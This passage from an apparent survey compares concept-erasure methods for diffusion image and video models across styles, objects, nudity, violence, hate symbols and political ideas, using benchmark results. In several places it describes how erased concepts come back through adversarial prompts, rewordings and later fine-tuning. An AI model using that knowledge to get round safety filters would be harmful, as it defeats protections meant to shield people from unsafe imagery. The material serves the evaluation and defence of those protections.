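Styles do not resist erasure when judged by unlearning accuracy alone. Forget-Me-Not removed the target from 88.48% of pictures when it was a style and from 45.64% when it was an object. Seven of the nine methods had higher unlearning accuracy on styles than on objects. The exceptions were SPM and SalUn, and SalUn's two scores differ by less than a percentage point.

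### What Forget-Me-Not damaged

Forget-Me-Not damaged other concepts much more when it erased a style than when it erased an object. After it erased a style, the classifiers recognised other styles in 56.77% of pictures and objects in 46.60%. After it erased an object, they recognised other objects in 90.63% and styles in 73.46%. The average of the two accuracies was 30 points lower after erasing a style, whereas for six of the nine methods it was higher.

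Such damage also inflates unlearning accuracy. A model that produced only noise would score close to 100%, because the classifier would rarely detect the target. *Compensation-free Machine Unlearning in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models by Eliminating the Mutual Information* (2026) gives a milder example, in which a model whose "Monet" style had been erased with SalUn sometimes failed to draw the requested object too.

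Comparing the target with other concepts of the same kind partly accounts for this. After Forget-Me-Not erased a style, the classifier still found that style in 11.52% of the pictures generated from prompts naming it, compared with 56.77% for other styles, a gap of 45 percentage points. For objects, the figures were 54.36% and 90.63%, a gap of 36 points. Forget-Me-Not therefore suppressed a chosen style somewhat more selectively than a chosen object, but it also did a great deal of general harm.

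The wide map may explain the harm, because removing a style means changing how nearly every patch responds to the prompt. Nobody has tested this.

The weak result on objects may come partly from the set-up. For every target, *UnlearnCanvas* ran textual inversion for 500 steps on 20 pictures, then suppressed attention to the resulting tokens for 100 steps. It tuned the settings by grid search but did not use the target's plain name. In Forget-Me-Not's own experiments, inverted tokens failed on "airplane" although the plain word had worked. With plain names, the method might therefore score higher than 45.64% on objects, and the advantage for styles might shrink.

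### Better results with the same filters

*MACE* fails in the opposite way on this benchmark. It preserved other concepts well but removed the target style from only 54.69% of pictures, compared with 67.65% for objects, according to *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection* (Lee, Kim and Hwang, 2026). The weaker result on styles is consistent with MACE's reliance on outlines.

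| Method | Style erased | Other styles kept | Object erased | Other objects kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *MACE* | 54.69% | 89.85% | 67.65% | 98.52% |
| Text-encoder edit by Basu and colleagues | 96.40% | 93.91% | 94.00% | 98.37% |
| Lee and colleagues | 96.20% | 92.67% | 96.20% | 97.77% |
| *SPARE* | 99.96% | 99.45% | 98.55% | 97.88% |

The second and third methods change only the first block of the text encoder. Lee and colleagues train that block so that the target's vectors in the last block move towards those of a broader term, such as "painting" for Van Gogh. Both methods do about as well on styles as on objects, which supports Basu and colleagues' finding that a style can be erased through its name.

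Mola, Pereira and colleagues (2026), in *SPARE*, report the best overall scores in the table, with cross-domain retain accuracies of 98.16% for styles and 99.82% for objects. *SPARE* trains a LoRA module with two losses:

L_forget = ‖ε_ref(x_t, replacement) − ε_θ(x_t, target)‖²

L_retain = ‖ε_ref(x_t, c) − ε_θ(x_t, c)‖²

Here ε_ref is the original model's noise prediction, ε_θ is the prediction of the model being trained, and c is a prompt for something to keep. The first loss trains the model to respond to the target's name as the original would respond to another name. The second keeps all other responses the same. Switching the module off recovers the original model, so there is no need to keep a second copy of the model during training.

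For the benchmark, Mola and colleagues replaced each style with another of the 60 presets, for instance "Van Gogh" with "Meta Physics". They also took the material for the second loss from the benchmark, so the model was trained on many of the concepts whose retention was later tested. *SPARE* can also restrict training to the weights most involved in the target, but the team switched this off for the main test, so the high retention comes from the second loss. They have not yet tested whether the choice of replacement matters, or whether an erased concept returns under adversarial prompts or after further erasures.

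The experiments also suggest that styles differ in when they take shape during generation. After only 50 training steps on the late, low-noise part of the process, the classifier no longer detected "Picasso" in any picture, while training on the early part left it in 52%. For "Artist Sketch", late training left the style in 82% of pictures and early training in 50%. Late training worked better for five of the seven styles tested. A schedule like *MACE*'s, which trains mostly on late steps, would therefore suit some styles better than others.

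SAeUron, a recent method that uses sparse autoencoders, erased styles with 95.80% unlearning accuracy and kept more than 99% of everything else. *Weeding Out Bad Seeds* (2026) made smaller gains by choosing the starting noise more carefully during training, raising the unlearning accuracy of four existing methods by up to 4.10 points on ten styles.

### Presets and painters

These results apply less to real artists than readers might assume from the filter names. Every "Van Gogh" picture in the benchmark has passed through the same filter, and every caption names the style in the same words. The preset styles don't occupy a bounded region of the image, but each has a fixed look and a token that names it.

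Real painters are less uniform. *UnlearnCanvas* trained another classifier on WikiArt, a collection of paintings by many artists. It named the right artist for 85.4% of paintings it had not seen before, but for only 41.2% of pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 56.7% from version 2.0, both fine-tuned on the same collection. A method that did nothing would therefore score between 43% and 59% for unlearning accuracy on these artists. Much of the classifier's drop in accuracy probably comes from the models imitating the artists poorly, since it did far better on the real paintings.

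Tests on real artists tend to use a few famous names and a general-purpose AI model as judge. *Neighbor-Aware Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) lists ten artists but concentrates on Van Gogh and the illustrator Kelly McKernan, and uses GPT-5 to judge whose style a picture shows. *Concept Removal Guidance* (2026) uses the same two artists, with GPT-4o as judge, and reports that the exact ranking of methods changes with the judge.

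CLIP scores have a different weakness. *EGLOCE* (2026) argues that CLIP captures what a picture shows but largely misses brushstrokes and other fine textures. This casts some doubt on the CLIP-based tests of 100 artists' styles in *MACE* and *EraseAnything++*. A picture's score could stay fairly high after Van Gogh's brushwork is gone, or drop because the subject changed even though the brushwork remains.

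A real painter's style can also appear in a picture when the prompt doesn't name the painter. *Editing Massive Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) changed the model so that it treated "Vincent van Gogh" as "a realist artist". His style then disappeared from pictures of several of his works, but "The Starry Night" could still appear, apparently because the model had memorised the painting. Erasing the title as well as the name fixed this. *RealEra* (2024) checks whether a style returns without the painter's name, using descriptions such as "the famous Post-Impressionist painter from the Netherlands". In *Automating Evaluation of Diffusion Model Unlearning with (Vision-) Language Model World Knowledge*, Yeats, Hannan and colleagues (2025) found that descriptions can bring back Van Gogh's erased style without naming him. The style tests in *ActErase* (2026) cannot detect such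 leakage because each prompt combines a painting's title with the painter's name.

Erasing a painter can also damage the model's ability to draw subjects associated with him. For example, a method that erases Van Gogh might make the model worse at drawing stars. *Co-occurring Associated REtained concepts in Diffusion Unlearning* (2026) tests directly for this kind of damage. Presets don't have this problem, because Fotor applied every filter to the same photographs.

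Zhang, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *From Concept Erasure to Style Purification*, compared artists' styles with objects and celebrities, using more than 70 successfully erased targets of each kind. For each of the original model's 16 cross-attention layers, they replaced only that layer with the edited model's version and measured how much of the target disappeared. The effect was spread over the equivalent of about 11 equally important layers for artists' styles, 10 for objects and fewer than 4 for celebrities, calculated as 1/Σp_u², where p_u is layer u's share of the total effect.

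Zhang, Zhang and Liu conclude that styles are not compact units in the way that objects are, but they measured only a small difference between the two. They found a large difference between both of these and celebrities, which may be partly due to measurement, because they used a face recogniser for celebrities and CLIP for styles and objects. Their results are also consistent with the finding by Basu, Rezaei and colleagues that two layers can control a style in Stable Diffusion 1.5, because a method that trains every layer may spread its changes widely even if changing two would have been enough.

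Their results on collateral damage show a clearer difference. For each target, they chose 24 other concepts, split equally into three groups ranging from closely related to unrelated. When an object was erased, 39% to 41% of the damage fell in the closest group and 27% to 29% in the most distant. When an artist's style was erased, the damage was spread almost evenly, with 34% to 35% in the closest group and 33% to 34% in the most distant. Many erasure methods protect a list of concepts similar to the target, but such a list would miss much of the harm from erasing a style.

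### One object in one style

Some erasure requests target a style only in combination with something else. For example, a platform might allow pictures of a public figure, but not in the style of a particular film studio. This combination has no single token to suppress, and the model must keep both the figure and the style for other prompts.

*UnlearnCanvas* tested how well methods forget 50 combinations of a style and an object, such as dogs in the Van Gogh style. Forget-Me-Not's unlearning accuracy was 45.37%. It still produced the target style with other objects in 68.73% of pictures, and the target object in other styles in 62.74%. ESD's unlearning accuracy was 91.42%, but it kept the style in only 4.88% of pictures and the object in 14.72%, so it had in effect erased the style and the object separately. None of the four methods with an unlearning accuracy above 50% kept the style or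 the object in more than 36% of pictures.

These scores look worse than they are because a picture counted as a success only if the classifiers found neither the dog nor the Van Gogh style. A dog drawn in another style counted as a failure, although it would satisfy most people making such a request. Forget-Me-Not's 45.37% is therefore not directly comparable with its 88.48% for whole styles.

Xiao, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Concepts Erasing*, designed a method for this task. It works on the features in the middle of the U-Net, where the image is at its most compressed. For a target such as cats in six forbidden styles, the program keeps a running average μ of the features h(x) of cats in the permitted styles. It then trains the model with

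L = −cos(μ, h(x)) for cats in permitted styles

L = +cos(μ, h(x)) for cats in forbidden styles

The first line pulls permitted cats towards the average, and the second pushes forbidden cats away from it. The ordinary denoising loss, applied to everything except the forbidden pictures, preserves the rest.

When the method erased six styles of an object together, the classifier failed to find the object in 87.07% of pictures in those styles. It still recognised the object in 89.36% of pictures in permitted styles, and it recognised other objects 85.63% of the time. When the method erased the styles one after another, the three figures were 91.13%, 84.24% and 82.52%. ESD reached 100% on erasure in that test, but only 11.91% on permitted styles and 23.97% on other objects. On SDXL, a larger version of Stable Diffusion, the method scored 100%, 98.10% and 89.78% on the same three measures.

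Xiao and colleagues define success differently from *UnlearnCanvas*. A picture passes if the classifier does not detect the object, whether or not the style remains, so an unrecognisable shape with Van Gogh's brushstrokes would pass. The method also needs labelled pictures of the object in both permitted and forbidden styles. *UnlearnCanvas* supplies these, but a living artist who has never painted a cat could not supply pictures of cats in their own style. Xiao and colleagues have not tested whether someone could recover the erased combinations.

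### Erased styles that return

Requests to erase styles are likely to arrive one at a time, so *UnlearnCanvas* also tests erasing six styles in sequence from the same model. With ESD, unlearning accuracy for the first style fell from 100% at the start to 75% after the sixth erasure, while average retain accuracy fell from 77.46% to 12.95%. By the end, the classifier recognized the first erased style in a quarter of the images prompted for it, about twice the average rate for concepts the model was supposed to keep.

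SalUn gives better evidence that a style can return, because the model still worked reasonably well after six erasures. Its average retain accuracy was 60.19%, but unlearning accuracy for the first style had fallen from 84% to 64%. The team concludes that some knowledge of an erased style stays in the model and later training can reactivate it. Adversarial prompts provide similar evidence, since unlearning accuracy fell below 60% for all nine methods when the team searched for five extra tokens to bring each target back.

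Styles erased with Forget-Me-Not did not return. After the sixth unlearning request, unlearning accuracy was at least 99% for all six styles, but average retain accuracy had fallen from 82.39% to 8.76%. The model could by then draw almost nothing recognisable, so it could not draw the erased styles either. The sequence included only styles, so it does not show whether erased objects return less often.

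### What a forgotten style should look like

Unlearning accuracy measures only whether the target is absent. In *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth*, Cho, Hwang and colleagues (2025) apply a stricter standard: an erased model should behave like one that never learned the target. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on the *UnlearnCanvas* pictures without the "Monet", "Picasso" and "Van Gogh" presets, then prompted the model for those styles.

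When a prompt asked for Van Gogh, these models produced pictures in a distinct style of their own, with browns, blues and wavy backgrounds, and they did so consistently when the team repeated the training with different random seeds. ESD and EraseDiff, which score nearly 100% on unlearning accuracy, produced pictures with little style. Cho and colleagues argue that this reveals the erasure, because anyone who notices that a model's pictures are bland only for Van Gogh can infer what its developers removed.

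To measure the difference, they generate pictures with both models and compare how likely each model finds them:

FADE = E_R[log(p_R(x) / p_U(x))] + E_U[log(p_U(x) / p_R(x))]

R is the model that never learned the preset, U is the erased model, and E_R and E_U are averages over the pictures that each generates. A score of 0 means that the two behave identically. Diffusion models do not give exact probabilities, so the team estimates the score from how well each model predicts the noise in the other's pictures. The results for Van Gogh were:

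| Model | Unlearning accuracy | FADE |
|---|---|---|
| Before erasure | 0% | 108.2 |
| Never fine-tuned on the preset | 99% | 1.92 |
| ESD | 100% | 209.4 |
| EraseDiff | 98% | 327.8 |
| SalUn | 26% | 216.9 |
| Scissorhands | 88% | 149.2 |

The second row compares two models that never learned the preset, trained with different random seeds. All four erasure methods left the model further from that standard than it was before erasure, and the same happened with Monet and Picasso. SalUn also erased Van Gogh far less well here than its 86.26% average in the *UnlearnCanvas* test would suggest. Cho and colleagues used default settings, while the *UnlearnCanvas* team tuned SalUn, so results for a single style may depend heavily on tuning.

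Whether a bland picture counts as a failure depends on why someone wants the style removed. A person who asks a company to delete their data may want the model to behave as if it had never been trained on that data. A painter who objects to imitations mainly wants them to stop, so a bland picture is enough. *SPARE* might come closer to meeting the first, stricter standard because it replaces the target style with another distinct one, but nobody has measured this.

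The comparison models had also already learned something of Van Gogh's style. They were never trained on Fotor's preset, but they started from Stable Diffusion 1.5, which had been trained on billions of web pictures, and Tu and colleagues list Van Gogh among the few painters whom the closely related version 1.4 imitates reliably. Blue and brown pictures with wavy backgrounds may therefore reflect this earlier training on the real painter's work. The style classifier marked 99% of them as free of Van Gogh's style, but it had been trained to recognise only the filter. A method could erase the filter, score 100% on the benchmark and still leave the model able to imitate Van Gogh's paintings from its earlier training.

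## Actions, violence, hate and political ideas

Prompts can name a painter's style, but a fight or a political movement can appear in a picture whose prompt never names it. People may also disagree about which pictures show a given concept. Nearly everyone can tell whether a video shows a kick, but opinions differ more about nudity, and still more about violence, hate and political ideas, roughly in that order. This matters for testing because an erasure score means little unless people agree on which pictures contain the target.

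### Erasing a kick from a video

A viewer can recognise an object in a single frame, but an action is a change from one frame to the next. A still picture of a raised leg could show a kick, a dance step or a stretch. Unlike image models, video models therefore encode each frame's position in time, so they might represent a motion outside the cross-attention layers that most erasure methods edit.

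Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Motion Concept Unlearning in Video Diffusion Models*, looked for this knowledge in Wan2.1, a text-to-video model with separate cross-attention layers. They zeroed the text vectors of a verb such as "kicks" in all 30 of these layers. A motion score based on a video version of CLIP fell by an average of 0.70 across six motions, though it hardly changed for "punch". When they instead removed the encoding of time, they lost the kick along with camera movement and nearly all other motion. Cross-attention is therefore the better place to erase a single motion. This is encouraging for attention suppression, although Liu and Zhang did not test an attention loss.

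Liu and Zhang tested ESD on the same layers. Its training loss fell by about 97%, but the motion score fell by only 0.23 on average and rose slightly for three of the six motions. They suggest guidance is responsible, because it multiplies whatever trace of the motion remains. For example, if training leaves a fifth of the difference that "kicks" makes to a prediction, a guidance weight of 5 restores that difference to its full unguided size. But ESD erases people and styles from image models that also use guidance, so guidance can't be the whole explanation.

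Liu and Zhang's own method, MUTE, leaves the weights alone and corrects each step of generation:

1. Predict the velocity v(c) for the prompt as written.
2. Predict it again, v(c̃), with the verb's text vectors replaced by the average of all the text vectors.
3. Take the difference d = v(c) − v(c̃) as an estimate of what the verb contributes.
4. At each position in the video, divide the size of d by its largest size anywhere. This gives a mask M, which is close to 1 where the motion happens and close to 0 in the background.
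5. Subtract 5 · M ⊙ d from v(c), then apply guidance as usual.

In the cases examined, the largest values of d were more than 20 times the average. For a kick, these values lay on the person's body and whatever it touched. By this measure, a kick occupies a fairly compact region, even though Tang and colleagues found that a verb's attention map spreads beyond its subject and object.

Across 20 motions, MUTE lowered the score by 1.24 on average, compared with 1.09 for VideoEraser (a method designed for objects and unsafe content), 0.33 for ESD and 0.09 for UCE. Seventeen volunteers compared MUTE with VideoEraser on one video per motion. They preferred MUTE's suppression in 57.9% of judgements and VideoEraser's in 12.1%, and saw no clear difference in the rest. MUTE worked less well on CogVideoX, a model with joint attention. The average score fell from 0.90 to 0.61, but the scores for six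 of the 20 motions rose.

The automatic score overstates how precisely MUTE finds the motion. When Liu and Zhang replaced d with a random direction of the same size, the score for five motions still fell by 1.19, compared with 1.84 for the real method. Almost two thirds of the measured suppression could therefore come from disturbing the video in any direction. Scores for single motions are also unstable. MUTE had no effect on "punch" in one comparison (−0.08) and its largest effect in another (+3.81). The main test used at most three prompts per motion.

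MUTE also has no effect unless the prompt contains the target verb. Someone who asks for a man "booting a door open" would still get a kick unless the developer had also listed "boot". Actions are therefore hard to erase for technical reasons, since people rarely disagree about whether a video still shows a kick.

### Counting nudity

Much of the research on unsafe content uses I2P (Inappropriate Image Prompts), a prompt set released with SLD (Safe Latent Diffusion), a method that steers generation away from a list of unsafe terms. *Receler* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2023) describes I2P as 4,703 prompts written by real users and drawn from a larger public collection. They fall into seven categories: hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, sexual content, shocking content and illegal activity. Researchers usually check the resulting pictures with NudeNet, which detects exposed body parts,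 and Q16, a classifier built on CLIP that flags inappropriate pictures in general.

Even for nudity, the result depends on what researchers count. Earlier tests used as their baseline the 743 exposed body parts that unedited Stable Diffusion 1.4 produced on I2P. In Huang and colleagues' breakdown, 381 of these were armpits, bellies and feet. *Six-CD* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2024) counts only genitals, buttocks, the anus and female breasts, which lowers the baseline to about 320. Under this stricter definition, Forget-Me-Not's reduction barely changes, from 44% to 43%, while Receler's improves from 85% to 91%.

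Many I2P prompts are also weak tests, because they seldom produce the intended content. Moon, Lee and colleagues (2024) note in *Holistic Unlearning Benchmark* that NudeNet gave a probability of nudity above 50% for only 2.8% of the pictures in the original study, and that Q16 flagged only 37.2% as inappropriate. A method therefore gets credit for clean pictures that the unedited model would have produced anyway. To address this, Ren and colleagues ran each prompt several times and kept a subset that produced unwanted content in at least four out of five attempts. Moon and colleagues used a language model to write about 10,000 new prompts per concept. For violence, the model listed themes such as "War", "Murder" and "Bloodshed", then combined up to three of them in each prompt.

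### Is violence harder to erase than nudity?

Receler was an early attempt to make erasure withstand rewording. It adds a small trainable module after each cross-attention layer and trains it with ESD's negative guidance. A penalty discourages the module from changing patches that attend only weakly to the target's name. Meanwhile a second process searches for artificial prompts that bring the target back, and the module trains against those too. Huang and colleagues tested it on all seven I2P categories. The first column of figures gives the percentage of the unedited model's pictures that either detector flagged. The others give the share of those flagged pictures that remained after erasure, so a figure above 100% means that the method made things worse:

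| Category | Flagged before erasure | Forget-Me-Not | SLD | ESD | UCE | Receler |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 44.2% | 85% | 51% | 61% | 82% | 65% |
| Harassment | 37.5% | 67% | 59% | 64% | 79% | 58% |
| Violence | 46.3% | 103% | 69% | 76% | 74% | 59% |
| Self-harm | 47.9% | 98% | 63% | 70% | 64% | 52% |
| Sexual | 60.2% | 98% | 87% | 58% | 42% | 49% |
| Shocking | 59.5% | 98% | 68% | 67% | 69% | 58% |
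| Illegal activity | 40.0% | 93% | 55% | 67% | 73% | 53% |

Forget-Me-Not had almost no effect on violence or sexual content. Receler cut flagged pictures by 41% for violence and 51% for sexual content. The gap between the two was much wider with adversarial prompts from a tool called Ring-A-Bell, where Receler still produced violence in 59.2% of pictures but nudity in only 1.1%.

Ren and colleagues divide targets into general concepts (harm and nudity) and specific ones (celebrities, characters, objects and styles). Their "harm" category includes violence, suicide, hate and humiliation. Moon and colleagues test violence separately. The table below adds results for Flux from *GEM* (Grebe, Braun and colleagues, 2026), which used "bloody gore" as its violent target. It too gives the share of the original model's unwanted pictures that remained after erasure.

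| Model | Method | Violence or harm | Nudity | Named people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Forget-Me-Not | 94% | 99% | 32% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | ESD | 66% | 15% | 2% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | UCE | 70% | 13% | under 1% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | *MACE* | 35% | 5% | 3% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | SLD | 41% | 51% | under 1% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | ESD | 51% | 43% | 14% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | UCE | 95% | 100% | under 1% |
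| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | *MACE* | 54% | 77% | under 1% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | SLD | 53% | 44% | 2% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Receler | 41% | 32% | 1% |
| Flux | GEM | 60% | 38% | 0–1% |

Violence is harder to erase than a named person in every row, and for eight of the ten methods that Ren and colleagues tested. The exceptions are SDD, which left about the same share of both, and SEGA, which barely erased celebrities. Forget-Me-Not removed about two thirds of the celebrity pictures but almost none of the harm or nudity, which is the best evidence so far for the remark in its paper about abstract concepts. However, it also left 75% of the object pictures, so it did not succeed with every kind of concrete concept.

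The comparison with nudity is less consistent. In Moon and colleagues' test, four of seven methods left more violence than nudity, and the other three left less. UCE left 13% of the nudity in one benchmark and all of it in the other. The set-up probably explains much of this, since they trained one model to forget nudity, violence and disturbing content together. Ren and colleagues' figures for *MACE* are also uncertain. Their detailed table gives a harm rate of 27% after erasure, which is the figure used here, while their text gives around 55%, but *MACE* left more harm than nudity by either figure.

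Ren and colleagues attribute the difficulty to wording, because a developer can give a method like ESD only a limited list of terms, but the vocabulary of harm is almost unlimited. They had the same problem when they built their benchmark, which needed a second version of each prompt without the target to test whether a model keeps the harmless part. For celebrities they could delete the name, but for harm and nudity they had to edit the prompts by hand.

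### Gore by name and gore in context

GEM's experiments offer a more direct test of this explanation, because they use both simple and varied prompts. For a target prompt c and a safe replacement ĉ, GEM compares the edited model's prediction with two predictions from the original model:

d_safe = ‖v_new(c) − v_old(ĉ)‖

d_unsafe = ‖v_new(c) − v_old(c)‖

L = max(0, d_safe − η · d_unsafe)

Training moves the new prediction towards the safe one and away from the unsafe one. With η = 1, the setting for nudity, the loss reaches zero once the new prediction is at least as close to the safe one as to the unsafe one. Grebe and colleagues train only the query and key projections, so GEM changes where the model attends, much as EraseAnything does.

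The simple prompts resemble "a photo of bloody gore" or "a photo of a naked person". The varied ones come from a public collection of risky prompts. Each figure is the percentage of unsafe pictures:

| Method | Gore, simple | Gore, varied | Nudity, simple | Nudity, varied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited Flux | 100 | 83.9 | 77 | 51.6 |
| ESD | 4 | 73.7 | 56 | 46.9 |
| UCE | 50 | 79.8 | 73 | 49.3 |
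| Concept ablation | 66 | 79.0 | 53 | 32.8 |
| EraseFlow | 20 | 65.5 | 42 | 36.7 |
| GEM | 0 | 50.8 | 10 | 19.6 |

On simple prompts, every method erased a larger share of the gore than of the nudity, and ESD removed nearly all of the gore. On varied prompts, ESD removed only about an eighth of the gore, and GEM, the strongest method, left more than half of the pictures unsafe. Testing with only the concept's name would have made gore seem easy to erase.

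Missing words are not the only cause. Grebe and colleagues selected varied gore prompts that all contained the word "blood", so the methods had a closely related word to work with. Their gore detector, Q16, may account for some of the gore measured after erasure, because it flags disturbing pictures of any kind. If a method removed the blood from a battlefield but left the corpses, the picture could still count as unsafe. NudeNet detects particular body parts, so it would not make the equivalent mistake for nudity.

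Stronger erasure of such broad targets also does more damage to other concepts. After Moon and colleagues used ESD to erase nudity, violence and disturbing content from one model, it could not generate a baby in any of ten attempts, and it also failed every time with a doll. With UCE, the model could still generate both, but almost none of the targeted content was erased.

### Hate

On I2P, SLD cut flagged pictures by 49% for hate prompts and 31% for violence prompts, while Receler cut them by 35% for hate and 41% for violence. These figures don't establish that hate is about as easy to erase as violence, because neither detector is designed to detect hate. A bloody face generated from a hate prompt counts as a failure, and a clean, well-drawn racist caricature may count as a success. Ren and colleagues' benchmark has the same limitation, because it includes hate under harm and uses Q16 to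 detect both.

Extremist symbols are a separate problem and may be technically easy to erase. A swastika has a name, a clear outline and a fixed shape, so erasing it should be more like erasing a cartoon character than erasing violence. GEM removed the character Stitch from all 100 test pictures. Applying that result to hate symbols is an inference, because none of these benchmarks includes one as a separate target. Erasing the swastika would also remove it from pictures of the Second World War, and might remove a similar religious symbol from pictures of Hindu and Buddhist temples.

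Much hateful imagery contains no such symbol. A prompt that names only an ethnic group and an animal might produce a degrading cartoon. The cartoon is hateful because it compares the two, and suppressing attention to those words would harm ordinary pictures of both.

Reference pictures could introduce prejudice of their own. In *Hidden Bias in the Machine*, Porikli and Porikli (2025) prompted Stable Diffusion 1.5 for photos of a terrorist, and human labellers judged that 98% of the people in the images looked Middle Eastern. If a developer used such pictures to make the model forget terrorism, any method that changes how the model draws what the references show would risk damaging its pictures of Middle Eastern men.

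### What image models draw for a political idea

*UnlearnCanvas*, the benchmarks above and GEM's tests don't target any political ideas. The claims below are therefore inferences from what image models draw for political words and how well other kinds of concept can be erased.

Porikli and Porikli also asked Stable Diffusion 1.5 and Flux for photos of a communist, a fascist and other political figures, generating more than 50 pictures per topic. They labelled the apparent race, sex, age and build of the people:

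| "Communist" person | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Flux |
|---|---|---|
| Male | 96% | 100% |
| East Asian | 52% | 10% |
| White | 20% | 90% |
| Senior | 88% | 70% |
| Overweight | 50% | 90% |

Both models mostly generated older men, but about half of Stable Diffusion's looked East Asian and nearly all of Flux's looked white, so each model evidently has its own stereotype of a communist. If Forget-Me-Not used Flux's pictures of a "communist" as references, they would mainly show old white men's faces. Training on them might weaken the link between the word and those faces but leave its link to flags and parades intact, much as forgetting Daniel Craig made other James Bonds appear. Porikli and Porikli did not record flags or other symbols, so their results don't show how often these appear.

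The range of pictures is wider when the prompt doesn't ask for a person. *VISTA* (2026), an audit of models that interpret images, includes ten prompts for generating pictures about climate change. They ask for a protest march, melting glaciers, a solar farm, factory chimneys, a dried-up riverbed, wind turbines, a polar bear, a flooded street, a person with a protest sign, and a healthy coral reef next to a bleached one. Only the prompts for the march and the sign mention the climate, so a method that suppressed "climate change" perfectly would leave the other eight pictures unchanged. This would not clearly be a failure, because a picture of a polar bear on an ice floe need not be about climate change. For feminism, the set includes marches, historical photographs of suffrage campaigners, workplaces and symbols.

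Automatic detection would probably favour whatever is easiest to recognise. *Predicting the Politics of an Image Using Webly Supervised Data* (2019) describes a classifier trained to tell left-wing from right-wing images with help from the articles they appeared in. Its developers believe it relies on features such as logos and faces. If a benchmark used a similar classifier, an erasure method could score well by removing party logos and famous politicians while leaving other political content in place.

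### Where "communism" ends

Take a developer who wants a model to forget communism. The idea has a name, but people recognise it in pictures through flags, leaders' portraits, poster styles and crowds. Each of these is a different kind of target:

| What the developer erases | What would probably remain | What else would go |
|---|---|---|
| The words "communism" and "communist" | Pictures of Soviet flags, Lenin or a May Day parade, requested in those words | Illustrations for a lesson on communism, and cartoons that mock it |
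| The hammer and sickle | Portraits, posters and crowds | Accurate Soviet flags and war memorials, and protest posters with the emblem crossed out |
| The faces of Lenin, Stalin and Mao | Flags, posters and crowds | Historical portraits, caricatures, and Andy Warhol's prints of Mao |
| The style of Soviet posters | Photographs and films of the same subjects | Modern adverts and book covers that borrow the style |
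| Crowds with red banners | Flags, portraits and posters | Trade union marches, and some football crowds |
| All of these | Scenes that suggest communism in less familiar ways | Much of the visual history of the Soviet Union and Maoist China, along with most satire of both |

Existing results suggest how hard each step would be. The leaders should be the easiest to remove, since several methods remove a named person from nearly every picture. The emblem is compact and has a fixed shape, so it should also be fairly easy, though removing it might damage pictures of ordinary hammers and sickles. The poster style could probably be removed too, but Zhang, Zhang and Liu found that erasing a style damages distant concepts almost as much as close ones. Crowds would be the hardest because only what people carry is specifically communist, and a method that made red banners rarer would affect every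 march.

Forget-Me-Not could attempt the least destructive option, erasing only the word, but this would mainly affect people who say plainly what they want. A teacher who types "a poster explaining communism" would get a worse picture, while someone who wants propaganda could still ask for a heroic worker in front of a red flag.

Erasing everything in the table would stop more propaganda, but it would also block images that criticize propaganda. A cartoon mocking Stalin needs Stalin's face, and a picture of the Hungarian uprising of 1956 needs the flags from which protesters cut the communist coat of arms. Propaganda and satire often contain the same objects but differ in purpose, which an attention map does not record.

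Some of these difficulties are technical. A method might fail to remove the hammer and sickle when the prompt contains "Soviet flag", or it might ruin red flags in general. Researchers could measure both failures, and better methods could reduce them. A longer list of related words might also help. Han and colleagues' GrOCE builds such lists as a graph.

Even after such an improvement, a veteran's family, a historian and someone whose relatives died in a labour camp could disagree about whether a Soviet war memorial belongs to the target concept, and each could be describing the picture accurately. Most people agree on what counts as a kick or a celebrity's face, so a developer can measure success against that shared definition. To measure the erasure of communism, the developer has to choose a definition first, and a high score shows only that the model conforms to that choice.

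Such a choice can also be censorship. In their impact statement, Grebe and colleagues warn that developers could use erasure to suppress lawful expression, remove political content or enforce an ideology. They call for openness about which concepts a model has lost. For a political idea, users would learn little from the name alone, because "communism removed" could describe any row of the table. They would need to know which words, symbols, people and styles the developer had targeted, and which historical and satirical pictures the model could no longer produce.

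## Overlapping concepts and the limit on clean erasure

The concept "horse" is hard to erase cleanly, even though its meaning is far less disputed than that of "communism". After ESD erased "horse", the model still drew horses for prompts that mentioned only jockeys and racetracks. After STEREO erased the same word more aggressively, the model drew donkeys poorly. The first problem is called leakage, and the second is called collateral damage. *You Can't Have It Both Ways*, which Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues published in September 2026, argues that both problems have the same cause.

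On this account, horses and donkeys share part of the model's internal representation. If a method changes only a little of what the model uses for horses, the model can still generate them in other ways, but changing all of it also changes what the model uses for donkeys. If so, no erasure method could fully remove horses without affecting donkeys, whether or not it suppresses attention.

### Regions and their overlap

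To measure this sharing, Wang and colleagues record the output of one cross-attention layer at one step of generation and average it over all image patches. Each prompt p then has a single vector, its activation Φ(p). A concept's activation region is the set of activations from all prompts whose pictures contain the concept. Isolated points have no volume, so each region also takes in every point within a small distance ρ. The entanglement coefficient is

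κ = (volume of the target's region that other concepts' regions also cover) / (volume of the target's region)

A κ of 0 means that the target shares nothing, and a κ of 1 means that other concepts cover its whole region.

Nobody can compute these volumes directly, so the team estimates κ from samples. They run 50 prompts for the target and the same 50 for each of ten similar concepts, changing only the concept word. A similar concept counts as a neighbour if its average activation is close to the target's. The estimate of κ is the share of the target's 50 activations that lie within ρ of a neighbour's activation, where ρ is the median distance between two of the target's own activations. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, the estimates were 0.89 for dog, 0.82 for bear, 0.81 for horse, 0.77 for cat and 0.27 for castle.

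The team treats these figures as lower bounds, because concepts outside the ten candidates might cover more of the region. The figures also vary with the generation step and the layer measured. Castle's κ is 0.27 halfway through generation but 0.77 at step 10 of 50, and it ranges from 0 to 0.39 across six layers. The ranking of the five concepts is more stable than the values.

### Deriving the bound

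The theorem relates two quantities, ε and γ. ε is the highest probability, over all possible prompts, that the edited model generates the target concept, so complete erasure means ε = 0. γ is an upper bound on how far, on average, the edit shifts the activations for prompts about other concepts, so perfect preservation means γ = 0.

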